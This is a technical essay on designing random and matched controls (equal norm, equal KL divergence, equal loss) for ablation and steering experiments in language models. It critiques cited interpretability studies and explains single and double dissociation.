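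A more demanding control compares one set of important components with another. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with two forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained copies of the language model OLMo on transcripts of each kind of speech and ranked groups of neurons by how much they contributed to that training. They then overwrote the top-ranked groups in the original model, up to 2% of all groups, with random weights, and gave the damaged model a text version of a clinical language test.

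Damaging either the Broca set or the Wernicke set lowered the score more than damaging random sets of the same size. But as the researchers damaged more of the model, the scores for the two sets converged at a low level, giving little sign that either set was specific to one kind of impairment.

The two sets differed more clearly in OLMoE, a related model in which each layer has 64 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. There, the Wernicke set lowered the score faster than the Broca set. But a larger drop in one overall score shows only that the damage was more severe. Wang and colleagues give sample replies that seem to show different kinds of damage, but only for a single prompt.

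Their ranking may also have given the target sets an advantage over the random ones. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the training loss depends on that weight, so it favours groups with large weights. Overwriting the top 2% of groups would then destroy more of the model than overwriting a random 2%.

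## Is it enough to remove the same number of components?

A random control can remove the same number of components as the ablation being tested, of the same type and from the same layers, and still disrupt the model much less. Components differ in the size of their weights and outputs, and a few are so important that the model barely works without them. Researchers therefore also try to match the size of the change, which makes the comparison fairer, although changes of equal size can still damage the model by very different amounts.

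### A handful of units can break a model

The most extreme known case involves a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing one particular weight among billions could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce multiple-choice accuracy to guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage. Such "super weights" sit in the last matrix of an early MLP block, the matrix that writes the block's result to the residual stream.

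Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found something similar for neurons. They use the word broadly, for single outputs of several parts of the network. They added noise to a short text, ranked neurons by how much their outputs changed, and zeroed them from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models, this took 3 to 45 neurons.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
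|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose about 2,200-fold in the 72-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract mentions a rise of 20 orders of magnitude in connection with this model, but that rise occurred in Gemma-7B.

The Gemma figure is too large to come from lost information alone. A model with no information that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged model did far worse because it gave high probability to wrong tokens, so much of the harm must be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

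Qin and colleagues also tested three models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including programming, mathematics and factual questions. After the ablation, every model scored zero on every benchmark. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 28.7% to zero. Someone who had run only that test might have wrongly concluded that the three ablated neurons were specific to coding.

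A control that removed the same number of random neurons would have supported the mistake. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. The 72B model has over 1.1 billion neurons by the paper's count, so 1,000 random ones have about a 1 in 370,000 chance of including any of the critical three. But methods that rank components by their effect on a task are quite likely to pick such neurons, because every task depends on them.

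Testing neurons one at a time and averaging the results, as Huang did, might not reveal the problem either. Zeroing a single critical neuron usually did little, and the collapse came when the whole set was zeroed.

### Matching changes to the weights

Interventions on weights are usually matched by the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. Zeroing two weights of 3 and 4 is a change of size 5, while zeroing two weights of 0.3 and 0.4 is a change of size 0.5.

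Zeroed weights are simple to match. For each target weight, the researcher picks a non-target weight of nearly the same absolute value from the same matrix. The matrix matters because weights are typically larger in some matrices than in others.

In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version for edits that alter weights without zeroing them. They changed between 0.05% and 5% of the columns (the sets of weights attached to each input) in the weight matrices of 21 models to remove or replace the answer to a simple prompt. One edit made Llama-3.2-3B describe the astronomer William Herschel as an expert in chemistry.

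Their control works as follows:

1. For each edited column, pick another column of the same matrix whose norm ranks within 5% of the original's, or the nearest available.
2. Replace the direction of the edit with a random one.
3. Rescale the new edit so that it has the same norm as the original, both in each column and in total.
4. Discard the case if the norms still differ by more than 2.5%.

The targeted edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average, and the controls in 3.1%. When the edits covered all types of matrix at once, the rates were 49.5% and 3.3%. Some of the targeted successes are unimpressive, because an answer counted as removed whenever the model's new text left it out. But the controls rarely passed the same lenient test, so a change of this size does not usually remove an answer by accident.

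Cui and colleagues made only one random draw for each combination of model, concept and edit. With a single draw, the Monte Carlo p-value can't fall below 0.5, so the control can't show that any one edit was exceptional. They acknowledge that a single draw is not a null distribution. The average over many cases is much more informative, but the targeted edits had an advantage in that comparison. For each type of edit, they chose one of six strengths based on how well the targeted edits shifted the answers on the same ten concepts, then used that strength for the controls.

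The control also changed both the columns and the direction, so the large gap could be due to the choice of columns, the choice of direction, or both. Applying the original direction to random columns, and a random direction to the original columns, would distinguish these explanations.

Even an exact match on weights leaves their inputs out of account. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, changing the matrix by Δ*W* changes the output by Δ*W* *x*. If all the inputs were uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared change in the output would be

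E‖Δ*W* *x*‖² = σ²‖Δ*W*‖²,

and equal norms would mean equal disturbance. Real inputs vary enormously. A weight of 0.1 with an input of 50 adds 5 to the output, while an equal weight with an input of 0.5 adds 0.05. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for an extreme value entering and leaving the matrix, so a control matched on the weight alone would probably be far too mild. Matching the weight multiplied by the typical size of its input would be stricter. WANDA, the pruning method that harmed Swahili, ranks weights by this product.

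### Matching directions in the activations

Some capabilities and properties seem to correspond to a direction in the activations rather than to a particular neuron. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a vector along the direction while the model runs, and by directional ablation, which removes the part of the activation along that direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used an early form of the random control for directions in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier, and repeated this until no such classifier could find the property. If BERT then predicted words less well, it had presumably been using that property.

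The procedure can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many might hurt the model whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction considerably more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made little difference, even though a classifier could read it easily.

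Removing the same number of random directions doesn't control for how much of the activation those directions carry. In a space of *n* dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/*n* of an activation's squared length. Suppose an activation has length 100 in a model with 2,048 dimensions, and its component along the target direction has length 30. Removing a random direction would typically take away a component of length about 2. A fair control would subtract a vector of length 30 along the random direction, instead of only the activation's existing component.

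Steering is easier to match, because the researcher decides how long the added vector is. If the targeted intervention adds *v* to an activation *h*, the control is

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*v*‖ *r*,

where *r* is a random direction of length 1. Both interventions should take place in the same layer, because the same vector is a larger disturbance where activations are small.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to test whether a single direction can determine which language a model writes in. For each layer, it found the direction that best separated activations on English sentences from those on Chinese sentences. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, it then added a vector in that direction, five times as long as the average distance between the English and Chinese activations along it.

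| Steering in Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese characters, language direction | Chinese characters, random direction of equal norm |
|---|---|---|
| From English to Chinese | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| From Chinese to English | 0.1% | 86.6% |

Without steering, about 89% of the characters in the Chinese condition were Chinese, so the random vector hardly changed the language there. The top row is harder to interpret because a random vector that reduced the output to English gibberish would also score near zero. The share of Chinese characters therefore can't show whether the random vector did as much general harm as the targeted one.

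This method can damage a model's other abilities. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, the same model scored 92.0% without steering, 80.5% with moderate steering towards Chinese, and 0% with strong steering, because it no longer gave a valid answer. The output was still in Chinese every time.

Srivastav also used directional ablation to remove the language component while the model was writing Chinese. Removing it from the final layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, while removing it from early and middle layers changed little. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary for language identity.

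### Matching features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed list. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable topic or word. If feature *i* has activation *aᵢ* and direction *wᵢ*, ablating a set *S* of features subtracts the vector

δ = Σ *aᵢwᵢ*, summed over the features in *S*.

The decoded norm is the length of δ. It depends on the number of features, their activations, and the angles between their directions. Two features, each with an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1, give a decoded norm of 6 if they point the same way, about 4.2 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite.

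Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, matched the ablated features on decoded norm. They looked for features that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer. Ablating features that were active only in the direct answer, with a matched decoded norm, barely changed that probability.

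However, the shared features may just be the strongest ones. Ablating the same number of the most active features did only slightly more harm than ablating the shared ones, so the two sets may overlap a lot. If they do, a matched control has to come from weaker features, and it could reach the same norm without including any feature the model relies on heavily.

Other studies match features by how often and how strongly they are active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered practical questions. In 3.8% of responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. They found 26 features whose activity differed between responses paired with the right question and responses paired with the wrong one,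 and ablated them all.

| Features ablated | Responses with a successful self-correction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| 26 self-correction features | 2.8% |
| 26 random features matched for frequency and strength | 4.2% |

The drop from 3.8% to 2.8% is from about 185 responses to about 137, out of nearly 4,900 in each condition. The rise under random ablation was not statistically significant. The quality of the first attempt changed little, which counts against generic damage. The effect was at least as large on 20 new questions. However, only about half of the 26 features were more active when the response was off topic, and ablating only those features or only the rest reduced self-correction by a similar amount.

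The control has two weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues used only three random sets, too few to give a low p-value. They also matched the features on ordinary, unsteered responses but ablated them under steering. During off-topic passages that the model went on to correct, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active as in episodes without a correction. Ablation subtracts each feature in proportion to its activity, so ablating the 26 features probably disturbed the model more than ablating the random sets did in the passages that preceded a correction.

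The control still can't show what an equally large disturbance would have done at that moment, even if a feature involved in self-correction should be more active then and this is part of what makes it specific.

A similar problem arises in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies features that respond to a single word and its variants. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a type of autoencoder, ablating such a feature lowered the logit of its word more than ablating control features did. The controls came from the same autoencoder, and their average activation when active was within a factor of two of the target's.

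These controls had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median control changed the word's logit by −0.0012, compared with −0.37 for the single-word features. Cho and colleagues measured both at the positions where the single-word feature was active. Most features are inactive at any given position, so there may have been nothing to subtract for many of the controls, even if they activate strongly elsewhere.

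A significant difference can also be very small. In Gemma-2-2B with one type of autoencoder, ablating a single-word feature changed that word's logit by a median of −0.0024. If the other logits stay the same, that lowers the odds of the word by about 0.24%.

### Equal size, unequal harm

Matching would be enough if a model were equally sensitive in every direction, but it is not. For a small added vector *v*, the change in an output is approximately

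*g* · *v* = ‖*g*‖ ‖*v*‖ cos θ,

where *g* is the gradient, the direction in which that output rises fastest, and θ is the angle between *g* and *v*. A control of equal norm fixes ‖*v*‖ and leaves the angle to chance. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.02. A random vector would need to be roughly 45 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to have the same effect on that output.

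Almost any direction that reflects something the model computes will therefore beat a random one, much as almost any important set of heads beats a random set. Comparing two meaningful directions is a stricter test. Srivastav compared the original direction with one of equal size found by another common method. The original switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the alternative in 11.2%. For Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. The original was about twice as effective as the alternative, whereas the random vector had almost no effect.

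Stricter controls can also be made from real activations. For a different purpose, McKenzie and colleagues made steering vectors by running the titles of random Wikipedia articles through a model and subtracting the average activation. These vectors have arbitrary content but lie along directions in which the model's activations vary, so they are less likely than random directions to have little effect on the model.

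Cho and colleagues tried a stricter control for features. A single-word feature usually points in nearly the same direction as the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. Subtracting any vector close to the embedding might lower the word's logit, so they compared each feature with the five others in the same autoencoder whose alignment with the embedding was closest to its own.

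| Model and layer | Change in logit, single-word features | Change in logit, controls matched on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |

Removing the single-word features still did significantly more harm than removing the controls in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of the Llama model, however, removing the controls produced 69% of the effect, even though they were poorly matched. The median gap in cosine similarity between a feature and its controls in that model was 0.51. Closer controls might have produced even more of the effect, but the autoencoder contained hardly any, because nearly all features that align so closely with a word's embedding are themselves single-word features. This makes it very hard to separate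 the effect of that alignment from the effect of being a single-word feature.

Activation size is also a poor guide to which components are critical. Qin and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 most active neurons in each of their three largest models. This did more harm than zeroing random neurons, but the harm was modest compared with the collapse caused by zeroing three to seven critical neurons. A control matched to those few neurons on activation would have done almost no harm, so the critical neurons would have looked specific to whatever task the researcher tested. Matching by weight has the same limitation, as the magnitude-matched control in the coding study showed.

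## What changes when the control does equal harm to the whole model?

Changes of equal size can do unequal harm, so a loss-matched control changes however many components it takes to produce the same rise in general loss. If two ablations both raise perplexity from 8 to 12 but only one stops the model from coding, generic damage, at least as perplexity measures it, can't explain the difference.

### Building the control

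A single random lesion (a deliberate piece of damage) will rarely do exactly the right amount of harm, so the researcher makes a whole range of them:

1. Make many random lesions of the same kind as the targeted ablation *A*, from very mild to severe. Stronger lesions can remove more components, or shrink each weight further towards zero.
2. For each lesion, record the rise in general loss and the fall in the target score.
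3. Fit a curve *f* through these points. For any rise in general loss, *f* gives the fall in the target score to expect from random damage.
4. Measure the same two quantities for *A*. Call the rise in general loss *g*(*A*) and the fall in the target score *d*(*A*).

The estimate is then

specific effect = *d*(*A*) − *f*(*g*(*A*)).

Suppose ablating *A* raises general loss by 0.3 and lowers a coding score by 50 points. If random lesions that raise the loss by 0.3 lower the score by 15 points on average, the specific effect is 35 points. If they lower it by 48 points, nearly all of the drop is generic. Because random lesions scatter around the curve, a significance test should compare *A* with many lesions that raise general loss by about 0.3, using the same Monte Carlo p-value as before.

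A control that does equal harm to the whole model accounts for fragile tasks. As damage increases, a model fails at writing a long program sooner than at giving a one-word answer, but the researcher fits a separate curve for each task, so the curve for programming already includes that fragility. By the same reasoning, researchers can compare unlearned models fairly at equal general performance.

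The random lesions have to be of the same kind as the targeted one because the curve can differ between kinds. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed 30% of a model's attention heads or neurons and tested whether it could complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing random heads raised perplexity on simple stories from 11.54 to 140.10. Removing the neurons with the largest weights raised it only to 74.61 but harmed the task more. It left the right name's logit 2.475 below the wrong one's, compared with 0.706 below after removing random heads. Using the results for heads to predict the effect of removing neurons would therefore have underestimated the harm to the task.

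### The coding weights, compared by perplexity

A coding experiment by Kum and colleagues shows how much the choice of control can matter. They scored each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They left Python out of the code because the HumanEval problems use it. The coding region consists of the weights in the top *k*% for code, minus any that are also in the top *k*% for Wikipedia, so it contains at most *k*% of the weights.

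Kum and colleagues' control zeroed the same number of weights in each matrix, with the same distribution of magnitudes and no overlap with the region. In Llama-3.1-8B at *k* = 0.5%, only zeroing the region destroyed coding, but it also did far more harm elsewhere. The GSM8K score fell to 18.0%, compared with 74.5% under the control, and general loss rose by 0.61, compared with 0.13. They acknowledge the drop in mathematics and describe the region as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

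They tested regions and controls of four sizes in three models and in a fine-tuned version of each. Their results allow a rough loss-matched comparison, which they do not make. The table compares the smallest regions with the largest controls, because their amounts of general harm were the closest. Each cell gives the HumanEval score, with perplexity in brackets. The last column estimates the score that random damage would leave at the region's perplexity, assuming that the score falls linearly as loss rises.

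| Model | Intact | Control, *k* = 1% | Region, *k* = 0.1% | Expected from random damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 (8.29) | 47.0 (10.61) | 28.7 (15.48) | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 47.6 (8.36) | 31.1 (10.54) | 28.7 (10.94) | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 (6.26) | 29.9 (6.81) | 9.8 (7.42) | 21 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 25.6 (6.71) | 16.5 (7.24) | 9.8 (7.56) | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 (13.28) | 35.4 (16.76) | 34.8 (19.68) | 26 |
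| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 39.0 (12.14) | 21.3 (13.93) | 31.7 (15.65) | 6 |

For these small regions, most of the apparent specificity disappears. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the region and zeroing the control left almost the same coding score, even though zeroing the region did more general harm. In the fine-tuned version, zeroing the control hurt coding more. The region and control match most closely in perplexity in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the two coding scores differ by four problems out of 164. Only the original Mistral-7B shows a clear gap. Zeroing its region left a coding score of 9.8%, while random damage would be expected to leave about 21%.

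The larger regions are harder to judge because no control did comparable harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the region for *k* = 0.5% raised general loss by 0.61, while the strongest control raised it by 0.25. A straight line from the intact model through that control predicts that random damage of 0.61 would leave a coding score of about 24%. A line through the two strongest controls predicts about 8%. The specific effect would then be about 24 or 8 points, depending on a guess about the shape of the curve, whereas the original comparison suggested about 60.

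Comparing regions gives better evidence for specificity. When Kum and colleagues raised *k* from 0.1% to 0.25% in Llama-3.1-8B, the coding score fell from 28.7% to 3.7%, while perplexity improved from 15.48 to 13.78 and the GSM8K score rose from 40.5% to 47.5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, coding fell from 34.8% to 12.2% while perplexity stayed at about 19. General damage did not increase in either model, so it can't explain these drops.

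A larger region can do less general harm, probably because a higher *k* also excludes more of the weights that matter for general text. For example, a weight in the top 0.1% for code that ranks at 0.2% for general text belongs to the smaller region but not to the larger one.

The larger regions therefore probably do contain weights that matter particularly for code, but the fall from 62.8% to zero greatly overstates how specific they are. Each result also comes from a single run. Kum and colleagues then zeroed the original regions in 21 compressed or adapted versions of the models. Coding scores again fell to zero or close to it, while zeroing the controls left between 61% and 115% of the earlier score. This shows that the effect survives compression, but the controls were again matched on magnitude and not on harm.

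### A lesion too severe to interpret

The problem is more extreme in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. The study used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers fed the same story to six language models and fitted a linear model to predict activity at each point in the brain from the language model's final-layer activations. They then damaged the language models to see which weights the predictions depended on.

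To find these weights, they fine-tuned each model separately on novels in each of the three languages. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during training. The "core" weights are the 1% with the highest total scores across the three languages. Zeroing them reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32% on average.

It also severely damaged the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the roughly 152,000 a model would get by giving every token the same probability. A model this badly damaged would presumably fail at almost anything, so its failure to predict brain activity is weak evidence about what the core weights do in particular.

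The study included a control that zeroed random weights. But zeroing random weights usually does little damage, as in the coding study, so the comparison was probably between a ruined model and a working one.

The researchers recognise this and call for lesions of varying strength and for "matched-performance controls" that do the same overall harm by removing different weights. Varying the strength is essential here because, at a perplexity of 3.8 million, every kind of lesion may have destroyed everything the experiment could measure. Core lesions of, say, 0.01% or 0.1% of the weights might leave the model working well enough for an informative comparison.

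Their other experiment suffers less from this problem. They zeroed weights that mattered much more for one language than for the other two, which left the models working. Zeroing the English weights weakened predictions most for English speakers, and the same held for Chinese and French, so each lesion serves as a control for the other two. However, a model that is worse at English will probably represent an English story poorly, whatever its relation to the brain. A loss-matched control would need to damage other weights until perplexity on English text rose by the same amount.

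### Matching on changes in predictions

Some studies of steering already match harm, but they measure it with KL divergence instead of perplexity. The two are closely related. The KL divergence from the intact model's predictions to the altered model's is the average rise in loss on text that the intact model would write. Computing it requires no real text beyond the prompts, but it counts every change in the predictions as harm, even an improvement.

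Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They built it by averaging the differences in activation between paired examples. They then scaled it and every control vector until each produced a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy.

For small interventions, the resulting change in a behaviour score *s* is roughly

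Δ*s* ≈ √(2κ) × (*v* · ∇*s*) / √(*v*ᵀ*Fv*).

Here κ is the KL divergence, *v* is the direction, and ∇*s* is the gradient of the score. The Fisher information matrix *F* describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small step in any direction. With κ fixed, a vector has a large effect only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to how much it disturbs everything else, whereas matching on norm does not control for that disturbance.

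Luo and colleagues made three kinds of control vector, 320 of each. The steering vector raised the score, the difference in logits between two answers, by 4.23.

| Control vectors | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
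| Steering vector rebuilt with random pairs reversed | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Here, one in twenty random directions had more than half the effect of the real vector, whereas in Srivastav's language experiment a random vector of equal norm had almost no effect. The experiments tested different behaviours, but we would expect this difference if matching norms makes random controls too weak.

The steering vector convincingly beat the first two kinds of control but narrowly failed against the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01 set in advance. The third kind consisted of vectors made after randomly swapping sycophantic and honest examples within pairs, which was meant to destroy the distinction between them. But about a quarter of these vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it had similarities above 0.8. These four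 were largely copies of the original, so their success is weak evidence that its effect was generic. In a later experiment, a vector for switching from English to French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model, so the tests can be passed.

The choice between norm and KL can also change a conclusion when the interventions are nearly the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, altered a fixed group of features to make a model switch between "is" and "are". They compared the standard way of calculating the features' activations with an alternative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard version switched the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When they scaled the alternative to the same total norm, it missed 11 of those switches and added one. When they scaled it to the same KL divergence, it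 agreed with the standard version on all 304 inputs. A researcher who matched only the norm could have concluded that the two versions had slightly different effects.

KL matching isn't the best choice everywhere. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in a Gemma model, matching the norm separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching KL did.

### When the harm is hard to match

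A loss-matched control needs a close match, which can be hard to achieve. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. To check that a model was detecting the particular alteration rather than any disturbance, Ferrara calibrated random vectors to change the next-token predictions by the same amount. The match was almost exact in Qwen2.5-7B, with a divergence of 0.231 for the random vectors and 0.234 for the real alteration, but in Mistral-7B the random vectors overshot by about 40%. Ferrara did not calibrate the vectors for the other six models. The mismatch made little difference, because none of the eight models could reliably tell an altered run from a normal one.

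Overshooting is likely when damage comes in large steps. When Borobia and colleagues removed sets of six layers, for instance, the harm depended largely on whether the set contained the first layer. Weakening each layer's output by a fraction would allow much finer control than removing whole layers.

A random lesion can also be too weak even at its maximum strength. If the targeted components include a few that the whole model depends on, a random lesion may have to remove many times more components to do the same harm. It may then damage the model in a different way, for instance by spreading small errors across every layer instead of breaking one of them. Adding noise or larger vectors can do almost any amount of harm, but the damage may again be of a different kind. It's therefore worth trying several kinds of random lesion to see whether the estimate of the specific effect stays about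 the same.

Researchers can also check for equal harm after running the ablations. McKenzie and colleagues found that ablating their random features affected the quality of the model's first attempts about as much as ablating the self-correction features did.

Researchers can sometimes avoid most of the damage. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question shifts its answer to another about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Removing a single direction from the activations of Gemma-2-27B eliminated this influence, but perplexity rose 15-fold and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 23 points. Removing a random direction left 94% of the influence, but it may have done far less general harm.

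Armstrong tried weaker ablations and narrower ranges of layers, but in the worst-affected models these mostly reduced the effect along with the damage. Leaving the first token out of the ablation worked much better. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token, and it often carries extremely large activations. This ablation still removed the influence, but perplexity rose by only 10% and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.7 points. In 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models, perplexity rose by at most 1.3%. When *g*(*A*) is this close to zero, *f*(*g*(*A*)) should usually be small too, so nearly all of the effect remains after the correction.

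The five mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* may be a similar case. Removing them lowered general accuracy only a little. If it also raised general loss only a little, a mild random lesion would match that increase.

### Which text defines general loss?

A model's measured general loss depends on the text used to measure it. Kum and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2, which consists of English Wikipedia articles, and they had also used Wikipedia to decide which weights to spare. Their regions therefore excluded the weights most important for Wikipedia text, while the random controls could include them. Damaging the regions may have hurt the model more on other kinds of text than the WikiText-2 perplexities indicate. If so, even a control with the same perplexity would do too little general damage.

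Armstrong's results show that perplexity can miss large changes in a model's answers. Ablation that spared the first token raised the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B on WikiText-2 by only 0.3%, but it reversed the model's answers to 40% of the yes-or-no questions when they were asked alone. In Qwen3-4B, perplexity rose by 1.3% and 34% of the answers reversed. The ablated direction seems to carry part of these models' general tendency to answer yes or no, which matters little for predicting encyclopedia text. A control matched on WikiText-2 perplexity would have been extremely mild, so almost any harm to yes-or-no answers would have looked specific.

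Luo and colleagues point out that their KL matching holds only for the prompts and model settings they chose, and only for the first 16 tokens of each response. Two vectors that disturb short neutral responses equally could still have very different effects on a long mathematical solution. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several kinds of text, including some that resemble the target task in format but don't require the capability. For coding, these might be technical documentation and long structured lists.

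*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers neurons to make Hindi a model's default language, uses another check alongside KL-matched controls. It groups test prompts by how much the steering changed the model's predictions, on the reasoning that a robust method should still work on prompts where the predictions changed little. But the steering determines each prompt's group, so the groups may also differ in how easily the model switches language.

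### Correcting for too much

A loss-matched control can also hide a real effect, because a capability may contribute to general prediction. Suppose a component only copies names, and copying matters for 5% of the tokens in ordinary text. Removing the component raises the loss on those tokens by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, so general loss rises by 0.1. A matched random lesion that harms all tokens equally would raise the loss on copied names by 0.1. The specific effect is then 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, close to the full effect of 2, so the control hides little in this example.

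Now suppose another component only handles grammar, which matters for 80% of tokens. If removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, general loss rises by 1.6. A random lesion that raises general loss equally would also raise the loss on the grammatical tokens by 1.6, so the specific effect shrinks to 0.4. This component is just as specialised as the first, but the correction removes most of its effect because grammar matters for most tokens. The core weights in the brain study could be an example, since the researchers chose them for their importance to predicting text in all three languages. If predicting brain activity depends on general language ability, a loss-matched control would remove much of the effect the researchers wanted to explain.

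One remedy is to leave the target capability out of the measure of general harm. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 60%, "are" 20%, and all other words together 20%. An intervention that only swaps the probabilities of "is" and "are" produces a KL divergence of about 0.44 over the whole vocabulary. A control matched to that divergence would have to disturb the model's predictions considerably, although the intervention changed only the answer. If the researcher drops the two answer words and rescales the remaining probabilities, the divergence is zero.

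Zhang and colleagues tried this with their sparse autoencoder features, matching harm only on words other than the answers. For "is" and "are", this brought the alternative intervention closer to the standard one than using no scaling did. For "himself" and "herself", it moved the two further apart, even though the harm was successfully matched. Leaving out the answer words prevents the target effect from counting as general harm, but the effect on the remaining words may be a poor measure of how strongly an intervention acts on the answer.

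## What is learned by testing other tasks?

Researchers more often compare the effects of one ablation on several tasks than match two ablations for general harm. If removing certain heads ruins mathematics but not reading comprehension, they may infer that the heads serve mathematics. Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar conclusions from brain injuries, and they have found several ways such comparisons can mislead.

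### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, who struggle with language but can still do arithmetic. This could be because arithmetic doesn't depend on those areas, or because it is easier than language and a damaged system can still manage it.

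A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite effect, such as one that leaves a patient able to talk but no longer able to calculate. Arithmetic can't be both easier and harder than talking, so difficulty alone no longer explains the results.

Suppose a researcher removes two sets of components, X and Y, from a language model and records how many points the model loses on each of two tests.

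| Components removed | Points lost on programming | Points lost on a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 30 |

If *d*(X, A) is the number of points lost on task A after removing X, then

interaction = [*d*(X, A) − *d*(X, B)] − [*d*(Y, A) − *d*(Y, B)].

Here the interaction is (40 − 10) − (5 − 30) = 55 points.

A large interaction is not enough to attribute a capability to a component, because a difference in severity alone can produce one. Suppose mild random damage lowers the programming score by 10 points and the quiz score by 2, while severe random damage lowers them by 50 and 10. The interaction is (50 − 10) − (10 − 2) = 32 points, although the two lesions differ only in severity.

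The stronger evidence in the table is that X harms programming more than Y does, while Y harms the quiz more than X does. If the lesions differed only in severity, the more severe one would do more harm to both tasks. A marking scheme can't create this crossover either, as long as better performance always earns a higher score.

As the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice argued in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), even a crossover doesn't show that each task has its own module. Of 100 components, programming might use numbers 1 to 70 and the quiz numbers 31 to 100. Removing the first 30 would then harm only programming, and removing the last 30 would harm only the quiz, even though the tasks share the 40 in between.

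In 1995, David Plaut lesioned a neural network that used the meanings of words to pronounce them. Some lesions impaired the pronunciation of concrete words more and others impaired that of abstract words more, though the network had no separate module for either. Lesions of the same kind and severity also varied in their effects, so a pair of individual cases could be misleading.

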